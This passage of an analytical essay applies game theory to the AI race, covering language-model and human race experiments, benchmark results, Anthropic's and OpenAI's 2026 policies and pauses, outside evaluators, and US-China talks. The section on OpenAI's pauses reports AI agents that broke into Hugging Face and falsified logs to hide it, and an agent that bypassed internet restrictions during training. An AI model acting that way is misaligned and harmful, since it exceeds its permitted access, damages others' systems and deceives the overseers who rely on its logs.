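The experiment also tests only some of the remedies for a race. The players could not talk, inspect each other's work or sign an agreement, so they could only act unilaterally or bargain tacitly. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in most models of the AI race a catastrophe harms both sides, so losing the race offers no protection. The experiment is closer to a race in which a careless company risks a ruinous lawsuit. For that kind of danger, it suggests that raising an already large penalty may do little if each company is mainly reacting to the other.

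### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model made unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
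| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but averages are a poor guide to how individuals played. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the people. GPT-5-nano kept to three of them in 95% of its races, and Claude Opus 5 never used more than two. Human opponents might be cautious, aggressive or vengeful, but a company facing one of these models would meet nearly the same opponent every time.

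The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer unsafe moves as the maximum risk rose, from 100% of the time at a 10% risk to 72% at 60% and 54% at 90%.

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It moved unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate of one third suggests that it also mostly played safe at 60%. This behavior fits the whole-race payoffs for a player who expects its opponent to make the same choices it does. Such a player compares only mutual safety with mutual racing, and mutual safety is better whenever the maximum risk is above 13%. However, the model may not have reasoned this way, and it might play less safely against a different opponent.

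Language models may not follow the race well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a series of sensible-looking moves is not enough to show that they understand the race.

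A few words in the instructions could change the models' play more than any feature of the race. The researchers told some models that they represented an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference, but a description in the instructions is closer to an order than to a trait that a person brings to the game.

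Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of players. These results therefore cannot confirm or refute Oye's argument that more players make cooperation harder.

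Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87% regardless of its position.

### Language models in different games

The race experiments change the risk but keep the same basic rules, whereas *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models behave in different games. The researchers turned entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI, into stories in which two parties each make one choice, including stories about military escalation and election manipulation. Fifteen models played both parts, and the researchers counted how often the two choices produced the best result for the pair.

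The first version of *GT-HarmBench*, from February 2026, contained 2,009 scenarios, and the models chose the socially beneficial actions in 62% of them. A later revision reduced the set to 1,535 scenarios, and the models chose those actions in 61%. The figures below come from the revision.

| Game | Best joint result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
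| Chicken | 77% |

In the Battle of the Sexes, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, much as two governments may both want a treaty but prefer different terms. When the models couldn't communicate, they made the same choice slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin.

As the payoffs would suggest, the rate was higher in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt result is more worrying for those who think the AI race is a stag hunt, because the models failed to reach mutual restraint in more than 40% of cases, even though each was playing a copy of itself. When different models played each other, results across all the games were 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

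These rates depend on how the researchers presented the game. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the best joint result became about 11 percentage points less common in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models' choices matched the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, about 91% of the time. Much of the restraint in the first test therefore came from the story. For example, a model may hold back because it reads about a possible massacre.

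Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models by adding a description of each remedy to the story. All five increased the share of best joint results. Binding contracts raised it least, by 3 percentage points, and a trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised it most, by 31.

In chicken, however, two of the remedies backfired. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and to 26% with an exchange of messages. After receiving information that the other side would swerve, a model often drove straight, which is the best reply in chicken. This is unusually direct evidence that a remedy can help in one game and hurt in another, although the models only read about the contracts and never had to negotiate or enforce one.

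### Role-playing the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence from a richer game, *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play the United States, China and large technology companies over several turns. They decide what research to fund and can take almost any political action, openly or in secret. The paper draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

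Companies in these games usually raced. They often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. The players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner deploying its most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down usually required governments to step in, for example by nationalising a company. Even then, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Teams frequently stole one another's models or research secrets.

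Some of this resembles predictions from the formal models, especially Katzke and Futerman's warning that a state may attack a rival's project before it is complete, but the games don't test those predictions independently. The three people who ran the games also designed them, decided what happened when players took unusual actions, and helped write the paper. If they expected races to end in conflict, their decisions could have helped produce that ending. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. One aim of the game is to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, and many players already worked in the field or were training to do so.

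The games are more useful for showing what the simple experiments leave out. Participants in the Prolific study could not steal the rival's progress or bomb its data centre, and no government could order both companies to stop.

### Players, governments and companies

A government choosing how fast to develop AI has more at stake than someone who might lose £2, and it has months to decide and staff who can work out the payoffs. It should therefore be less likely to ignore the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk. But its staff might not stop it from matching its rival's last move. Leng found that reciprocity worked in Soviet–American relations, where the stakes were enormous and both sides had plenty of advisers. Reciprocity is the result from the human experiment that is most likely to hold outside it.

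Language models are poor substitutes for governments, because their play varies so much with the model and the wording. Their behaviour matters more directly if officials or executives ask them for advice. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a LessWrong summary of the first version of GT-HarmBench, describes the model as a counsellor to decision-makers. An official who describes a crisis in human terms may then get advice to hold back, while a colleague who gives the same model a payoff table gets advice to arm. They would need to ask the question in several ways and see whether the advice changes before relying on it.

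## Have AI developers and governments tried restraint, reciprocity or negotiation?

AI developers and governments used all three of the 1985 strategies in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its own training, Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices and OpenAI partly followed, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks. None of the agreements described below limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They still offer some evidence of how the companies and states rank the outcomes, though that evidence is weak wherever a company or state with different preferences would have done the same.

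### A promise that depends on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a form of unilateral restraint. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund describe this promise as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

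Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, and the last row of the table shows a fourth that the appendix omits.

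| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
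| Rivals are close and at least one lacks strong measures | None |

A company with stag hunt preferences holds back when its rivals do and carries on when they do not. One with prisoner's dilemma preferences would do the same if it expected rivals to retaliate. The commitments are evidence against deadlock, because a company with deadlock preferences would not delay even if every rival did. They are also evidence against chicken and harmony, in which a company holds back when its rivals race.

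But the second commitment requires nothing of Anthropic until all the relevant rivals have strong safety measures. A company that expected this never to happen could make the same commitment and race anyway. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. Anthropic also requires "strong evidence" that they have met it, so it has not promised to wait if it is unsure. Its board can also change the policy, as it did in February. The appendix was still in place in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

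Anthropic's ranking of outcomes seems to depend on how demanding the safeguard is. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry whatever others do, which resembles a harmony game. It does not guarantee this for models that could automate AI research, where the recommended security is much more demanding.

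The February change is weak evidence about whether unilateral restraint works. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others pressed ahead, had not yet arisen. The old promise had therefore never held Anthropic back long enough to show how its rivals would respond. Under the new promise, Anthropic offers to wait while it is ahead but is free to race once an unsafe rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms would instead slow down together at that point.

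### OpenAI's pauses

During a safety exercise in the summer, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

OpenAI then interrupted its own work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet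 curbs* (September 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in return. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused some higher-risk training that summer. But it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's latest incident, and Google announced a new leading model on 30 September. These launches relied on earlier training, so they do not prove that either company kept up its pace of development.

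OpenAI's decision to stop while its rivals continued is not enough to show that it prefers S to P, although a literal reading of the model would imply that preference and so rule out all three of the orderings that can sustain a race. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, and an AI system that its developer cannot control is of limited use in a race. Even a company with deadlock preferences would stop a training run whose agents were breaking into other people's computers. It might also fear the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

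The pauses are therefore evidence only against the view that OpenAI will press on whatever the risk to itself. We would learn much more from a pause of many months taken while OpenAI had sound models ready and rivals were advancing.

Shelving a release is also different from halting development. xAI chief Elon Musk made this distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model spares the public some danger, but if the company keeps improving that model, rivals see less of the company's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a lag in observing rivals' progress makes joint pacing harder to sustain.

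### Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

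Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, which resembles the opening move in Osgood's GRIT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

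Anthropic moved first. On 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

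Details of the two arrangements come from a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's terms further, as do the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

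| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records for an agreed set of questions |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks with employees who are not pre-approved require OpenAI's involvement |
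| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Anthropic has therefore carried out its commitment with one evaluator, at least according to its own description of the terms. Its other partners have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

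OpenAI's assessment programme is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later White House accord, without mentioning the pledge.

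Downs and Rocke's cautious reciprocator would answer a larger concession with a smaller one. If OpenAI is a cautious reciprocator, Anthropic should keep its evaluators in place and expect OpenAI to move closer. But a company that wanted credit for openness while giving up as little as possible would have made the same offer, and so might one that sincerely interpreted "employee-like access" differently. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one, so OpenAI will soon have to decide whether to renew these arrangements and on what terms. That decision will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its first offer.

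Even giving evaluators full access would not show that either company prefers mutual restraint. Evaluators make restraint easier to verify but do not impose it. According to CNA, AI companies present evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. A company with deadlock preferences could accept evaluators to satisfy customers or regulators and keep racing.

They still carry risks for the companies. Reuters had reported that both companies sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a commercial version of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. Access is riskier for a company that is secretly accelerating than for an honest one, but only if evaluators look for the acceleration and report it in time. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model with a 6% annual hazard,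 pacing survived a lag of at most about five months. A four-month assessment, followed by disputes over redactions, would use up most of that. Apollo's questions also concern whether models subvert human control, not how fast OpenAI is moving.

Amodei's call for pacing, if sincere, is harder to reconcile with deadlock. He wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that he prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. But he may still prefer racing while others hold back, so his call fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. He may also have had commercial motives. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the essay was marketing. A leading company might also welcome limits that kept its rivals from catching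 up.

Amodei also tries to influence rivals through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. He also described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies then took an interest in those practices. This approach changes a rival's payoffs, because careless companies lose staff. Unlike reciprocity, it could therefore sway a rival with deadlock preferences. The drawback, as Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

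### Washington and Beijing

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' statements side by side, and they differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI".

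On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said that the two countries had established the dialogue as a first step and were setting up the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. His remarks confirm that the arrangement had lasted into November, but not that the round promised for that month took place.

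Both sides could want all this whatever game they are in, since even two states with deadlock preferences would want to avoid a war by mistake. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. The incident channel deals mainly with what Downs and colleagues called problems of control and interpretation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. Without a warning, the victim might mistake the accident for an attack.

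China agreed to talks on AI as part of an eight-point package that also covered $30 billion of reciprocal tariff reductions, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Oye would recognise this as linking issues. The agreement therefore does not show how much China values talks on AI, or what it would have accepted on AI alone.

The channel would become more informative if the two governments made it work. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Taking on these duties would require each government to give up some secrecy, which neither has done by announcing a dialogue.

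Trump's own statements suggest that he favours racing. According to Alberto, he rejected Amodei's slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He made similar remarks at the end of the month and also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

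The first remark is about T and S, the payoffs from winning and losing, and leaves out R, much as Nicholson's railway memorandum did in 1903. It suggests that Trump ranks P above S, which counts against chicken and harmony but fits all three games that can sustain a race. The remark about brakes seems closer to deadlock. But a president with stag hunt preferences would also refuse to brake alone if he doubted that China would follow, and one preparing to negotiate might hide his interest in a deal to get better terms. His answer to an offer of verified, mutual restraint would distinguish these cases, but neither government has publicly made such an offer.

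### A voluntary accord

Four days after the summit's results became public, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026).

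The accord had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators. Its common standard may also make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. But it reveals very little about companies' preferences, because a company can hire an auditor and still develop AI as fast as before.

Meta's signature illustrates this. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). If each company's own interests reliably lead it to delay unsafe models, the game is harmony and nobody needs an agreement. Zuckerberg's position also fits deadlock, since a company that prefers the race, perhaps because a slowdown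 would leave it behind, would say the same. It fits a prisoner's dilemma badly, because in that game a company gains from mutual restraint and has a reason to want it enforced.

Some of the companies' employees take a different view. In a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, they ask for tools that would make it possible to pace AI development. They are asking for verification and coordination, which help in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt but not in deadlock. But the letter expresses its signatories' preferences, not their employers'. A company's ranking of outcomes may depend on which of its factions prevails, as with the State and Defense departments in 1955.

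### Two races at once

American developers compete with one another and, alongside their government, with China. The contest with China can change how they rank the outcomes of the contest at home. Suppose each of two American companies gets T = 5 if it races while the other paces, P = 3 if both race, and S = 0 if it paces while the other races. If both pace, each gets 6 as long as Chinese developers stay behind, but only 2 if Chinese developers use the time to overtake them. If the chance of being overtaken is *w*, the expected payoff from both pacing is R = 6 − 4*w*.

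| Chance that China overtakes | Game between the American companies |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Stag hunt |
| 25% to 75% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 75% | Deadlock |

Two executives who feel the same way about safety and about each other can therefore disagree about pacing because they disagree about China. An executive can also sincerely support both a slowdown at home and tougher competition with foreign rivals. The Indian Express reports that Amodei supports both. He insists that pacing must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also backs restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their systems on the outputs of American models without permission. In the example, such measures lower *w*, which makes it easier for American companies to hold back together.

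Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A proposal meant to reassure OpenAI can thus confirm Chinese fears. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. If so, the controls could make China more likely to take the kind of gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe.
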